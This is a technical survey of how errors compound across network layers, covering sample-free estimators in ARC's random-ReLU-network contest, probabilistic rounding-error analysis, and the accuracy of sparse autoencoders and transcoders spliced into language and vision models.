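Several of the best published entries used the same fixed directions. They took up to 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, chosen so that any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, and ran the network in both directions along every axis. This covers the sphere of directions evenly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the write-ups, reports that random inputs gave almost three times the squared error of the full set in one team's comparison. It also describes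 a proof by the contestant kaileh57 that, for very wide random networks, no other fixed choice of at most 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can have an average error more than about 0.02% below that of the full set.

Published entries may not represent the whole field. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than his, nearly all without a write-up.

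Layer-by-layer analysis still helped some of the samplers. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a hybrid that scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than random sampling. It computes the mean activations at layer 9 with a fitted version of moment propagation and compares them with the sampled means there. The difference shows which way the sample is off by chance. The program then predicts the resulting error at the last layer and subtracts most of it, which lowered the final error by 18%.

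hyojun_kwon's *Phase 1 write-up* (2026) shows why the correction comes from the middle of the network. The means at layer 1 are known exactly, but they say little about the last layer, and using them reduced the sampling variance only about 1.2-fold. The layer before the last would reduce it about 110-fold if its means were known exactly. But by then the computed means are so far off that using them is worse than not correcting at all. Layers 5 to 8 worked best, with a reduction of 2.4-fold.

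### What happens to the higher orders

The same *Phase 1 write-up* measured how much the third cumulants improve on covariance propagation at width 256.

| Layers | Squared error with K = 2 divided by squared error with K = 3 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 46 |
| 8 | 55 |
| 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 1.3 |

If both errors grew exactly as in the conjecture, this ratio would halve each time the depth doubled. Instead, it held steady over the first doubling, then fell about sevenfold over the second and sixfold over the third. The K = 3 error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over the same doublings, compared with 8 per doubling in the conjecture. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which only sets an upper limit, but the growth was still speeding up at 32 layers. With K = 4, the calculation ran out of memory at 16 layers and, even with 122 gigabytes, at 32 layers.

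Team Puffi fitted powers of the depth to its own measurements at the same width. According to jamesrahenry, the squared error grew as L^2.69 for K = 3 and L^4.13 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. A power fitted over a limited range of depths can hide a speed-up like the one hyojun_kwon found. In both sets of measurements, the advantage of a higher order shrinks as the network gets deeper. Why errors persist through all 32 layers depends on how the errors of different layers combine, which the next section covers.

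### A compressed fourth order

At width n, there are about n⁴ fourth-order cumulants, or 4.3 billion when n is 256. Team Puffi entered a second method that replaces them with a compressed version. The idea comes from cosmology, where astronomers survey a limited region of space to study how matter clusters. A density wave longer than the region jointly changes all the correlations they measure inside it.

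The same thing can be written down for activations. Suppose that their covariance matrix is Σ + aM, where M is a fixed matrix and a is a random number with mean 0 and variance v. For any single value of a the activations are Gaussian, with the same mean each time. Averaged over a, they are not, and the fourth cumulant of neurons i, j, k and l is

v · (MᵢⱼMₖₗ + MᵢₖMⱼₗ + MᵢₗMⱼₖ)

One matrix with n² entries thus produces all n⁴ cumulants. Team Puffi's method carries the third cumulants as usual and rebuilds the fourth after every ReLU from at most four such matrices. It uses fitted coefficients in place of v. Some combinations of these coefficients can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance, so the formula compresses the cumulants but doesn't literally describe how they arise.

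The team fitted the coefficients on 160 networks and tested them on 30 new ones. At layer 32, the compressed method's squared error was 77% lower than with K = 3 and 48% lower than with all the fourth-order cumulants. It used half of the Phase 1 budget, while the full K = 4 method would need on the order of 100 times the whole budget. The compressed method's error also grew more slowly with depth, as L^2.21.

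The compressed fourth order surprisingly beats the full one, probably because its fitted coefficients make up for some of the error from the fifth and higher orders, which the full method drops. Even so, the entry scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, 2.5 times worse than plain random sampling.

### Sixteen layers: cumulants pull ahead

The order reversed on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2. *Everything we tried*, published by 504aldo in September 2026, describes a third-order method that was then in about tenth place out of 139. 504aldo, a one-person team, directed the experiments and had Claude write the code.

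| Version | Mean squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation (ARC's example) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| With third cumulants | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| With an estimate of the fourth | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| Latest published version | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

Third cumulants made the estimate 88 times more accurate, compared with 1.3 times at 32 layers and width 256. The fourth-order estimate is even simpler than Team Puffi's. 504aldo found that, apart from the diagonal, the part of the fourth cumulant the method needs is nearly proportional to the covariance matrix, so one number per layer replaces a calculation that would have used almost the whole budget. 504aldo doesn't know why the two are nearly proportional.

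504aldo reports a lead over sampling of about 200-fold. This is the ratio of their scores, 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which reflect both accuracy and the number of operations saved. The error alone is about 56 times smaller than that of sampling with the full budget. Some of the reduction in operations comes from Strassen's algorithm, a faster way to multiply large matrices. A sampler could use it too, and without it the lead would be about 150-fold.

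The leading entries were better still. On 10 September, the top entry had an error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget. 504aldo could not work out how the leading entries achieved their results.

### Early layers still matter at the end

The method stores the third cumulants as a sum of contributions, one for each ReLU layer. A contribution starts when a ReLU makes the activations less Gaussian, and every later layer transforms it. By the last layer there are 15 contributions, and updating them takes 95% of the operations. Dropping the oldest contributions would save computation, and it would do little harm if their effects faded with depth.

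The older contributions don't fade enough to be dropped. When 504aldo kept only the four most recent contributions, the error rose to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, almost 50 times the normal value. In another comparison in the same post, keeping four or five contributions raised the error 6- to 14-fold. Skipping even one contribution roughly quadrupled the error, and replacing the old contributions with a summary of the current layer's statistics raised it 45-fold.

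Old contributions do become simpler, however. After one layer, the 128 strongest directions out of 1,024 account for 53% of a contribution's squared size, and after five layers they account for at least 92%. 504aldo therefore stores contributions in 384 shared directions once they have passed through four layers and in 224 after seven. Together these two steps saved almost a quarter of the operations and raised the error by less than 5%, but compressing a little further increased it sharply.

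In Boyen and Koller's approximate filtering, the distant past hardly affects the present, so errors about it matter little. But in these networks, the first layers' departures from a Gaussian still affect the means at the last layer, which counts against relying on damping to shrink early errors.

### Comparing the two shapes

To compare errors across the two phases, one has to divide each error by the variance of a single run in that phase. As a random ReLU network gets deeper, different inputs produce more similar activations, so this variance shrinks, and raw errors can shrink with it. In Phase 1 the variance was about 0.0405, according to a contestant's calibration that jamesrahenry reports. For Phase 2, 504aldo's sampling score of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ with 65,536 runs implies a variance of about 0.079.

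The Phase 1 covariance error, 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, comes from Henry. Team Puffi's percentages imply a third-order error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The Phase 2 errors come from the first two versions in 504aldo's table.

| Normalized error | 256 wide, 32 deep | 1,024 wide, 16 deep | Ratio | Conjectured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 8² = 64 |
| K = 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 500 | 8³ = 512 |

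The K = 3 figures fit the conjecture almost perfectly, with c ≈ 0.15 for both shapes, but this is partly luck. The write-ups used different networks, and combining Henry's covariance error with hyojun_kwon's factor of 1.3 would give a third-order error about four times as large in Phase 1. Two shapes are also too few to separate the effect of depth from that of width. Still, L/n predicts the size of the change, which spans more than two orders of magnitude.

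To beat sampling, a small L/n is not enough, because cumulant propagation also takes more computation. One run takes about 2n²L operations, and the K = 3 method takes about 30n³L², as much as 15nL runs. Sampling would reach an error of 1/(15nL) with those runs. Dividing the method's error by this gives

c(L/n)³ · 15nL = 15c · (L²/n)²

For K = 2, one pass takes as much computation as a number of runs proportional to n, so the same calculation gives a multiple of L²/n. In both cases, a network that is twice as deep must therefore be four times as wide for the method to keep its advantage over sampling. For K = 4, it must be almost six times as wide.

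With c = 0.15, the formula for K = 3 agrees fairly well with the reported results:

| Network | L²/n | More accurate method | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 wide, 2 deep | 1/64 | cumulants | 1,800 |
| 256 wide, 4 deep | 1/16 | cumulants | 110 |
| 256 wide, 8 deep | 1/4 | cumulants | 7 |
| 256 wide, 32 deep | 4 | sampling | 36 |
| 1,024 wide, 16 deep | 1/4 | cumulants | 7 |

Wu and colleagues measured a lead of about 1,000 for two layers and of 10 to 100 for four. At the Phase 2 shape, the original K = 3 method would be only about seven times more accurate than sampling, and it would need 3.7 times the allowed budget. 504aldo's version takes about 15 times fewer operations than the original and has half the error, mainly because it adds an estimate of the fourth cumulants. Multiplying 7, 15 and 2 gives the lead of about 200.

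### Is growth with depth avoidable?

Wu and colleagues believe that some sample-free method has an error that doesn't grow with depth, but they haven't found one. ARC notes that matching sampling is still an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. In that case L/n stays the same, so making the network larger doesn't lower the conjectured limit. Raising K would lower it only if c didn't grow too quickly. In Team Puffi's tests at L/n = 1/8, going from K = 3 to K = 4 reduced the error 2.3-fold, compared with the eightfold reduction expected if the constants were equal.

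The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its optimism on a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out. The conjecture is that for any computation that starts from a random input, some "mechanistic" estimator of the average output does at least as well as sampling. Informally, a mechanistic estimator works from the structure of the computation instead of running it on examples. The principle would cover deep random networks.

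A stronger version, that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, turned out to be wrong. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured this in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They counted an estimator as better if its squared errors at all budgets add up to a finite total. For sampling the total is infinite, because it grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. They found estimators with a finite total on several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

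After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. It disproves the conjecture in a setting that counts queries to a random function. The version about ordinary computation is very likely false too, though disproving it may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard. The counterexample is a deep chain of random maps, with as many layers as each map has states.

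For deep networks, this result rules out one way of finding a better method. If strict outperformance were always possible, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that achieve it, because it has a purely formal definition, while "mechanistic" still has none. The result doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues count it as only a small piece of evidence against the principle.

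## Do the errors of successive layers reinforce or offset each other?

With a gain of 1, equal errors from 32 layers add up to 32 times a single error if they are aligned, about 5.7 times if their signs are random, and even less if they tend to offset each other.

### Rounding errors

Mathematicians understand this question best for computer arithmetic. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so each operation multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where δ is a rounding error no larger than u, which is about 0.05% in 16-bit arithmetic. The classical bound on the relative error after n operations is nu/(1 − nu), which covers the case where every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. For 1,000 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, the bound is 95%, so it guarantees almost no accuracy.

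Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, proved a much smaller bound under two assumptions: the rounding errors are independent, and each has a mean of zero. The relative error is then at most about

λ√n · u

with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), which is 99.9% for λ = 4. For 1,000 operations, √n · u is 1.5%, and the errors they measured in sums of that length were around 1%. They also solved 944 systems of equations from real applications, and the bound with λ = 1 failed for only one of them. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which deals with testing the arithmetic of graphics chips, growth with √n matches observed errors far better than growth with n.

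Higham and Mary found two situations in which the errors grow faster. In one, they added 100 million products of random numbers between 0 and 1. After about a million terms, the running total was so large that adding another term often left the stored value unchanged. These errors all made the total too low, so their mean was no longer zero. In the other, they added the same number over and over. Every addition made the same rounding error until the total passed a power of two, so the errors were not independent. Huskey and Hartree had already seen rounding errors reinforce each other in this way on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

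Full independence isn't necessary. It is enough that each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* proves that a computer can guarantee this by rounding up or down at random, with suitable probabilities. A nonzero mean is more serious, and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) extends the theory to cover it. Suppose each layer of a chain with a gain of 1 adds a steady error b and a random error of typical size s. The expected squared total after L layers is

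L²b² + Ls²

After 32 layers, the steady part of the error contributes as much as the random part when b is only 18% of s. The error of a layer-by-layer analysis is likely to have a steady part, because the analysis applies the same formula to similar distributions at every layer.

### Replacing parts of the chain with the truth

In the 32-layer networks of the Alignment Research Center's contest, the final squared error of covariance propagation was 52 times the squared error from its last step alone. To find the cause, Henry replaced one part of the chain's description with its true value after every layer.

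| Replaced with the truth at every layer | Squared error at layer 32 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Variances | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All covariances, including variances | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

True means remove almost all of the accumulated error, but true covariances increase it.

Partly offsetting errors produce this pattern. Suppose that at every layer the Gaussian formula pushes the mean up by 9 units, and errors in the covariances push it down by 2. The mean then drifts by 7 units per layer, or 224 units over 32 layers. With true covariances, the downward push disappears and the drift rises to 288 units. This makes the squared error 65% larger, close to the 67% that Henry measured. Resetting the mean at every layer leaves only the last layer's 7 units. In this simplified picture, the covariance errors cancel only a little over a fifth of the upward drift from the Gaussian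 formula.

Correcting only the variances does even more harm because the next layer's variances depend on both the variances and the covariances of the current one. If the errors in the two partly cancel when added, correcting only one removes that cancellation. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), hyojun_kwon's full contest write-up, reports that the same replacement increased the final error tenfold.

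That write-up also shows that the offset depends on the means being wrong. Using the true covariances raised the final error by 4.7% when the means were uncorrected, but lowered it by 32% once a fitted correction had brought the means closer to the truth. An analyst who improves the covariances first may therefore wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

### Better steps can make a worse chain

The same problem affects improvements to the formulas. An Edgeworth correction adjusts a Gaussian estimate for the third and fourth cumulants. When Henry computed it from the true cumulants, the one-step error in the mean fell from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Similar corrections also made the variances and covariances much more accurate. But when Henry added these corrections to the running chain, the final error rose from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

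Henry's explanation is that the corrections upset the balance between errors in the means and in the covariances. hyojun_kwon points out that the statistics in a correction must also be consistent with each other. Skewness, for example, is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. If the third cumulant is exact but the chain's standard deviation has drifted, the skewness is wrong, and so is any correction based on it.

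Two more of hyojun_kwon's experiments show that more accurate single steps can produce a less accurate chain. Using a different family of curves to represent the distribution of each neuron's input made single steps about 28% more accurate, but the final error rose by 1.4%. A machine-learned step was 40% more accurate than the original formula on networks not used in its training. Repeated over 32 layers, however, it produced an error of 1.1 × 10⁻², about 120 times that of the original chain. Its small errors led to states unlike those in its training data, where its errors were larger.

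### A gain close to 1

Errors in the mean can build up over 32 layers only if later layers don't remove them. hyojun_kwon measured the gain for the mean at about 1 or slightly above.

If the mean of a ReLU neuron's input changes slightly, its mean output changes by Φ(μ/σ) times as much, which is the probability that the neuron is on. In the deep layers of these networks, a typical input mean is about three standard deviations from zero, so roughly half the neurons are almost always on and the rest almost always off. The neurons that are on pass an error through unchanged and the others remove it, so about half of the squared error survives. The next weight matrix, whose entries have variance 2/n, doubles the squared error on average, which returns it to about its original size. Near the input, the means are closer to zero, so less of the squared error carries over from one layer to the next.

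The networks are thus at the critical point of mean-field theory. Researchers choose the variance 2/n so that signals don't vanish over many layers, and this choice preserves errors in the same way.

hyojun_kwon also measured where the final error comes from by using true means in the first few layers and letting the chain run on its own after that. True means in the first 8 layers removed 56% of the avoidable squared error, and in the first 12 layers 71%. If every layer contributed equally and the gain were exactly 1, the first 8 layers would account for 25% with random signs, or 44% with aligned errors. The early layers therefore contribute more than their share, and later layers don't erase what they add. In Henry's tests, too, the one-step error was 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ at layer 8, over three times as large as at layer 32.

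### A steady overestimate

*Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that some errors reinforce each other. Its author, a contestant, ran covariance propagation on 100 networks and tried to predict the method's final errors from 15 quantities it already computes. Only the estimate itself was useful for predicting them. The computed means were too large by a nearly constant percentage.

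Multiplying all the final estimates by 0.992 lowered the mean squared error from 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.59 × 10⁻⁵. When pscamillo fitted the factor on 80 networks and tested it on the other 20, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6. On 12 networks, this multiplication gave a lower average error than tracking all third cumulants, which took about 500 times as much computation.

The best factor is 1.000 at the first layer and falls steadily with depth. An overestimate of 0.8% after 32 layers averages only 0.025% per layer, yet it accounts for about two thirds of the final squared error. ReLU networks without bias terms preserve this kind of error exactly, so if all the activations at one layer are 0.1% too large, all later activations will also be 0.1% too large, and any further overestimate adds to that.

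Nobody has derived the number 0.992. pscamillo first suspected skewness, but the skewness of the final layer's inputs averages about zero. The distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but most neurons are so far from the kink in the ReLU that a first-order correction for these tails gives a factor of 1.000. The overestimate gets larger in deeper networks and smaller in wider ones, so 0.992 applies only to networks of this shape.

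Two other measurements by pscamillo seem to suggest random signs instead, but errors that reinforce each other could produce the same results. In the first, the squared error grows almost in proportion to depth, as it would if random errors accumulated with a gain of 1. Aligned errors can grow at the same rate if early layers make larger errors than later ones, as they do here. The second compares the errors at successive layers neuron by neuron and finds a correlation of only 0.037. This correlation would be low even if the errors reinforced each other, because each weight matrix mixes all the neurons, so the fifth neuron of one layer has no special connection to the fifth neuron of the next.

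### Noise and steady bias

A steady bias can do more harm than random noise, as Henry found when trying to reduce noise. One version of Henry's chain uses third and fourth cumulants estimated from 4,096 random runs of the network, and sampling noise in these estimates causes about half of the remaining squared error. Henry applied a filter that shrinks the noisy values toward zero, a common method that reduces variance but adds some bias.

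The filter reduced the variance of the final estimates by 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. It also increased their squared bias by 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 16 times as much, and the total error nearly doubled. Shrinking every value turns random errors into a small error with the same sign at every layer. By the formula L²b² + Ls², a steady error b contributes 32 times as much to the squared total after 32 layers as random errors of the same size s. The ratio of 16 also depends on how much bias this filter added for each unit of noise it removed, so it is not a constant of these networks.

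Noise from different sources can also cancel. Some of the estimated statistics come from the same 4,096 runs and enter the chain with opposite signs, so their errors partly offset each other. When Henry removed the noise from the third cumulants alone, the final error rose by 13%. Henry also reports that the contestant radiant-allomancer independently tried adjusting estimates toward computed values at every layer. This raised the error four- to ninefold, because the bias in those values built up through the layers.

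The same distinction appears in algorithms that simulate quantum circuits layer by layer. *Pushing beyond the memory barrier in propagation algorithms with randomization* (2026) analyzes a method that sets small coefficients to zero and samples the others at random. At any one layer, the squared error from the dropped coefficients and the variance from sampling simply add. But the errors from dropping coefficients at different layers are correlated, so they accumulate coherently along the circuit.

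### Fitting corrections on the chain's own states

If corrections designed for true inputs fail, an analyst can fit them to the inputs that the chain actually produces. Henry ran the first layer of the chain on 40 training networks and fitted a linear correction that brought the results as close as possible to the true values. With this correction in place, he ran the chain one layer further and fitted the next correction, and so on through all 32 layers. Each layer's correction has 16 coefficients, which adjust the means, variances and covariances. A correction fitted this way accounts for both the drift from earlier layers and any cancellation of errors.

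On ten networks left out of the fitting, the mean squared error was 7.45 × 10⁻⁶. Henry had used these ten repeatedly to choose between designs, which could make the error look too low. On 56 networks used for neither fitting nor design choices, the error was 8.13 × 10⁻⁶ with corrections and 7.55 × 10⁻⁵ without them, a ninefold reduction.

Henry compares the procedure to DAgger, a method from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that has only seen an expert drive well has never seen a car drifting toward the edge of the road, so if its own small mistakes take it there, it doesn't know how to recover. DAgger lets the program drive, records the situations it gets into, and trains it on what the expert would have done in them. Henry's chain likewise learns from states that contain its own mistakes, with the true statistics in the role of the expert.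 DAgger repeats this over many rounds, whereas Henry fits each layer once.

The corrected chain is only slightly more accurate than sampling with the same number of runs. It needs 4,096 random runs to estimate its cumulants. The variance of a single run is about 0.0405, so averaging the outputs of those runs would give an error of about 0.0405/4,096, or 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly worse than the corrected chain's error. Henry's sampling entry, which used the full budget, reached 1.61 × 10⁻⁶. The experiment shows that corrections can work in a deep chain, but not that this chain is a good way to estimate the means.

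Other contestants fitted corrections without any sampling. hyojun_kwon's version corrects the means at every layer, using only statistics the chain has already computed. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained all the corrections together through the whole 32-layer calculation to make the final means accurate. Training used 499,000 random networks, and the error fell from 5.91 × 10⁻⁵ for plain covariance propagation to 1.63 × 10⁻⁵.

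| Correction | Random runs needed | Squared error after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication (pscamillo) | none | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% |
| Means at each layer (hyojun_kwon) | none | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 71% |
| All corrections trained together (Pepper) | none | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% |
| Each layer in turn (Henry) | 4,096 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 89% |

The three methods without sampling all remove about 70% of the squared error, although they range from a single fixed number to a model with 392,000 parameters. The close agreement is partly chance, because their networks and starting points differ. Still, it suggests that the steady overestimate is most of the error an analyst can correct without new information about the network.

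Where the correction happens also matters. When pscamillo tried to predict the errors at each layer with machine learning, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in the errors at layer 2 but none by the last layers. A correction applied early can use this predictability before it disappears.

### When training creates the offset

True means alone had cut the error of Henry's chain 37-fold, but in an earlier version of Pepper's chain, with an error of 2.09 × 10⁻⁵, true means at every layer lowered the error by only 3%. True second moments, the average products of pairs of activations, lowered it to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, and both together lowered it to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.

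Part of the difference probably arises because Henry's chain stores covariances, while Pepper's stores second moments and computes each covariance by subtracting the product of two means. In Pepper's chain, changing only the means therefore also changes the covariances, and may make them less accurate.

Training can also create new errors that offset others. Pepper added a learned correction to the second moments, which made the final means more accurate. But it made the second moments less accurate, with a large error concentrated in a direction close to that of the mean activations. Replacing the corrected second moments with the true ones now raised the final error from 1.82 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.50 × 10⁻⁵, so training had evidently produced an error that cancels others. This is useful if only the final means are needed, but it makes the intermediate statistics misleading.

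Another of Pepper's experiments suggests that chains don't tolerate noise well. Pepper took a chain trained with true third cumulants and added random noise as large as the error from the usual approximation. The final error rose 28-fold, to 1.96 × 10⁻⁴, and further training didn't fix it. A chain using the usual approximation, whose errors follow a pattern, could be trained to an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

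The amount of noise may explain why Henry's results look so different. Henry's sampled third cumulants were off by about 3%, while the squared error in Pepper's approximation was about half the variance of the true values. The formula for adding steady and random errors assumes that each layer responds in proportion to the error it receives, and large noise can push a chain far outside the range where that holds. A chain trained on one kind of error may also be especially sensitive to another.

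All of these experiments use random ReLU networks of one width and depth, without bias terms. Henry expects errors to offset each other in trained networks too, since the argument doesn't depend on random weights, but hasn't tested this. The fitted corrections are harder to transfer because they rely on many networks with the same statistics, which are easy to generate at random, while a trained model is usually one of a kind. Researchers who replace parts of a language model can get around this by fitting the replacements on many texts instead of many networks.

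## Do errors add up when sparse replacements are put into language models?

To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run a language model on billions of tokens of text, record the activation vectors at one place in the network, and train a small network to rebuild those vectors from a few active features. They can then run the model with the rebuilt vectors in place of the originals. This usually does little harm at one layer. Explaining the whole model requires replacements at every layer, and each one then receives the errors of those before it.

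### How an SAE and a transcoder work

Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models shows the usual design. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, compute two things from an activation vector x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line gives the strength of every feature, and there are many more features than entries in x. The function σ leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line adds up one direction for each active feature, multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes

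‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features for a person to read but makes the reconstruction worse. Part of the error is deliberate, because an SAE with enough features and no penalty could copy its input.

SAE features are hard to follow from one layer to the next because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out, a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This led them to explore transcoders. A transcoder uses the same two formulas, but x is the input of an MLP block and the training target is the block's output. When a transcoder replaces the block, a fixed number describes how strongly an earlier feature drives a later one along the residual stream.

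Predicting the output from the input can also be more accurate. For *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. They then gave an SAE and a transcoder the same number of features and the same limit of eight. At the layer they tested, the transcoder had a normalized squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

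### Measuring the damage at one layer

The fraction of variance unexplained is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the average vector. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than guessing the average.

The unexplained share of variance can differ a lot from other measures of relative error. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that the errors of all their replacements were less than 30% of the size of the original output, or less than 9% when squared. But they report only that explained variance was above 60%, so up to 40% could be unexplained. Both can be true of the same layer because the size of an output includes its constant average, which is easy to reproduce, while its variance does not.

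The rise in loss measures a replacement's effect on predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The KL divergence compares the altered predictions with the original ones, regardless of which token came next. If the original probabilities were exactly right, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. Because they aren't, a replacement can change many predictions without raising the loss much, and can even lower the loss by luck.

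*Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs, covering all 26 layers of one model and all 42 of another. Every layer has SAEs of at least two sizes for each of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The fraction of variance unexplained was about the same at all three places, but splicing in a residual-stream SAE consistently raised the loss more than splicing in an SAE at either of the other two.

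Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because a single block contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Suppose an MLP output is a fifth as large as the stream and its reconstruction has a squared error of 10%. The error is then 32% of the output's size but only 6% of the stream's. An SAE with the same squared error on the stream itself makes an error five times as large, and later layers receive only its reconstruction of the stream. Most attempts to replace many layers at once therefore replace the MLP blocks and leave the residual stream and attention in place.

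### Why one layer says little about all of them

Suppose replacing any one of a model's 32 MLP blocks raises the loss by 0.01. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, then goes up by about 1%, so the replacement looks almost perfect.

This test already includes any damping by later layers, because the error has to pass through them to reach the output. But it doesn't measure how 32 errors combine. The KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, and we can assume the loss does too. With 32 layers, the loss therefore rises 32 times as much as with one if the errors' effects on the output are unrelated, and 1,024 times as much if they all change it in the same direction. The table also shows a case in between, in which a tenth of each squared error is steady and the rest is random.

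| Steady share of each squared error | Rise in loss with all 32 replaced | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| all | 10.2 | (formula no longer valid) |

A rise of 10.2 on top of an ordinary loss of 2 or 3 would make the model worse than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, so the squared rule must have failed well before that point. The same result at one layer is therefore compatible with either a usable or a useless model.

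The real outcome may be worse than this calculation for two reasons. Researchers usually train each replacement on activations from the original model, but in the chain it receives inputs altered by earlier replacements. Networks also tend to do the same job in several places. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8 of their chess model, that all indicated that a bishop controls a certain square. Removing any one such feature hardly affected the output, but subtracting twice the contribution of each of the three lowered the probability of a checkmating move from 28.8% to 0.7%. Intact copies in other layers can make up for the errors of a single replacement, but replacing every layer damages all the copies.

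### Replacing every MLP block of a language model

Anthropic's work on circuit tracing includes the main test of a full chain. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a₁, a₂, … are the feature strengths at each layer, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

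ŷ_l = W(1→l) a₁ + W(2→l) a₂ + … + W(l→l) a_l

Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors at all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

The researchers trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model with 17 MLP blocks. The largest had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average normalized error was 11.5%. They then replaced all 17 blocks at once and let attention run as usual on the altered stream. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

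To exclude trivial cases, the researchers used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. These test prompts were fairly hard, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, 50% is low for a replacement that looks good at each layer. If each of the 17 replacements independently left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only about half the time.

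Agreement rose with the number of features. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, did worse with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues say that errors can compound across layers and that the transcoder was never trained on the altered inputs it receives in the chain. An obvious remedy is to train the replacements while they run together.

A larger model was harder to reconstruct. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the researchers used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the average error was 21.7%. That is almost twice the error for the research model, even though the researchers used about three times as many features for Haiku, both in total and active per token.

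### Twelve layers of a vision transformer

Accuracy is easier to follow through the layers of an image classifier. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the best match among written descriptions. Both have 12 layers, but ViT-B/32 cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and ViT-B/16 into patches of 16 by 16.

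The researchers trained the replacements on the original model's activations, then replaced more and more layers, starting with the last. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| MLP blocks replaced | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Last 9 | 75.4% | 76.5% |
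| All 12 | 68.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing only the last block changed the accuracy by 0.1 points, with a KL divergence of 0.007. Testing that block alone would not have predicted the 11.5-point loss from replacing all 12.

Replacing the layers with the worst reconstructions didn't lower accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The unexplained variance was at most 4% in the first and last layers and reached about 14% around the eighth to tenth. Replacing the last five layers, which include those three, left accuracy at 62.1%, slightly above the original 61.7%. Replacing all 12 lowered it to 51.1%.

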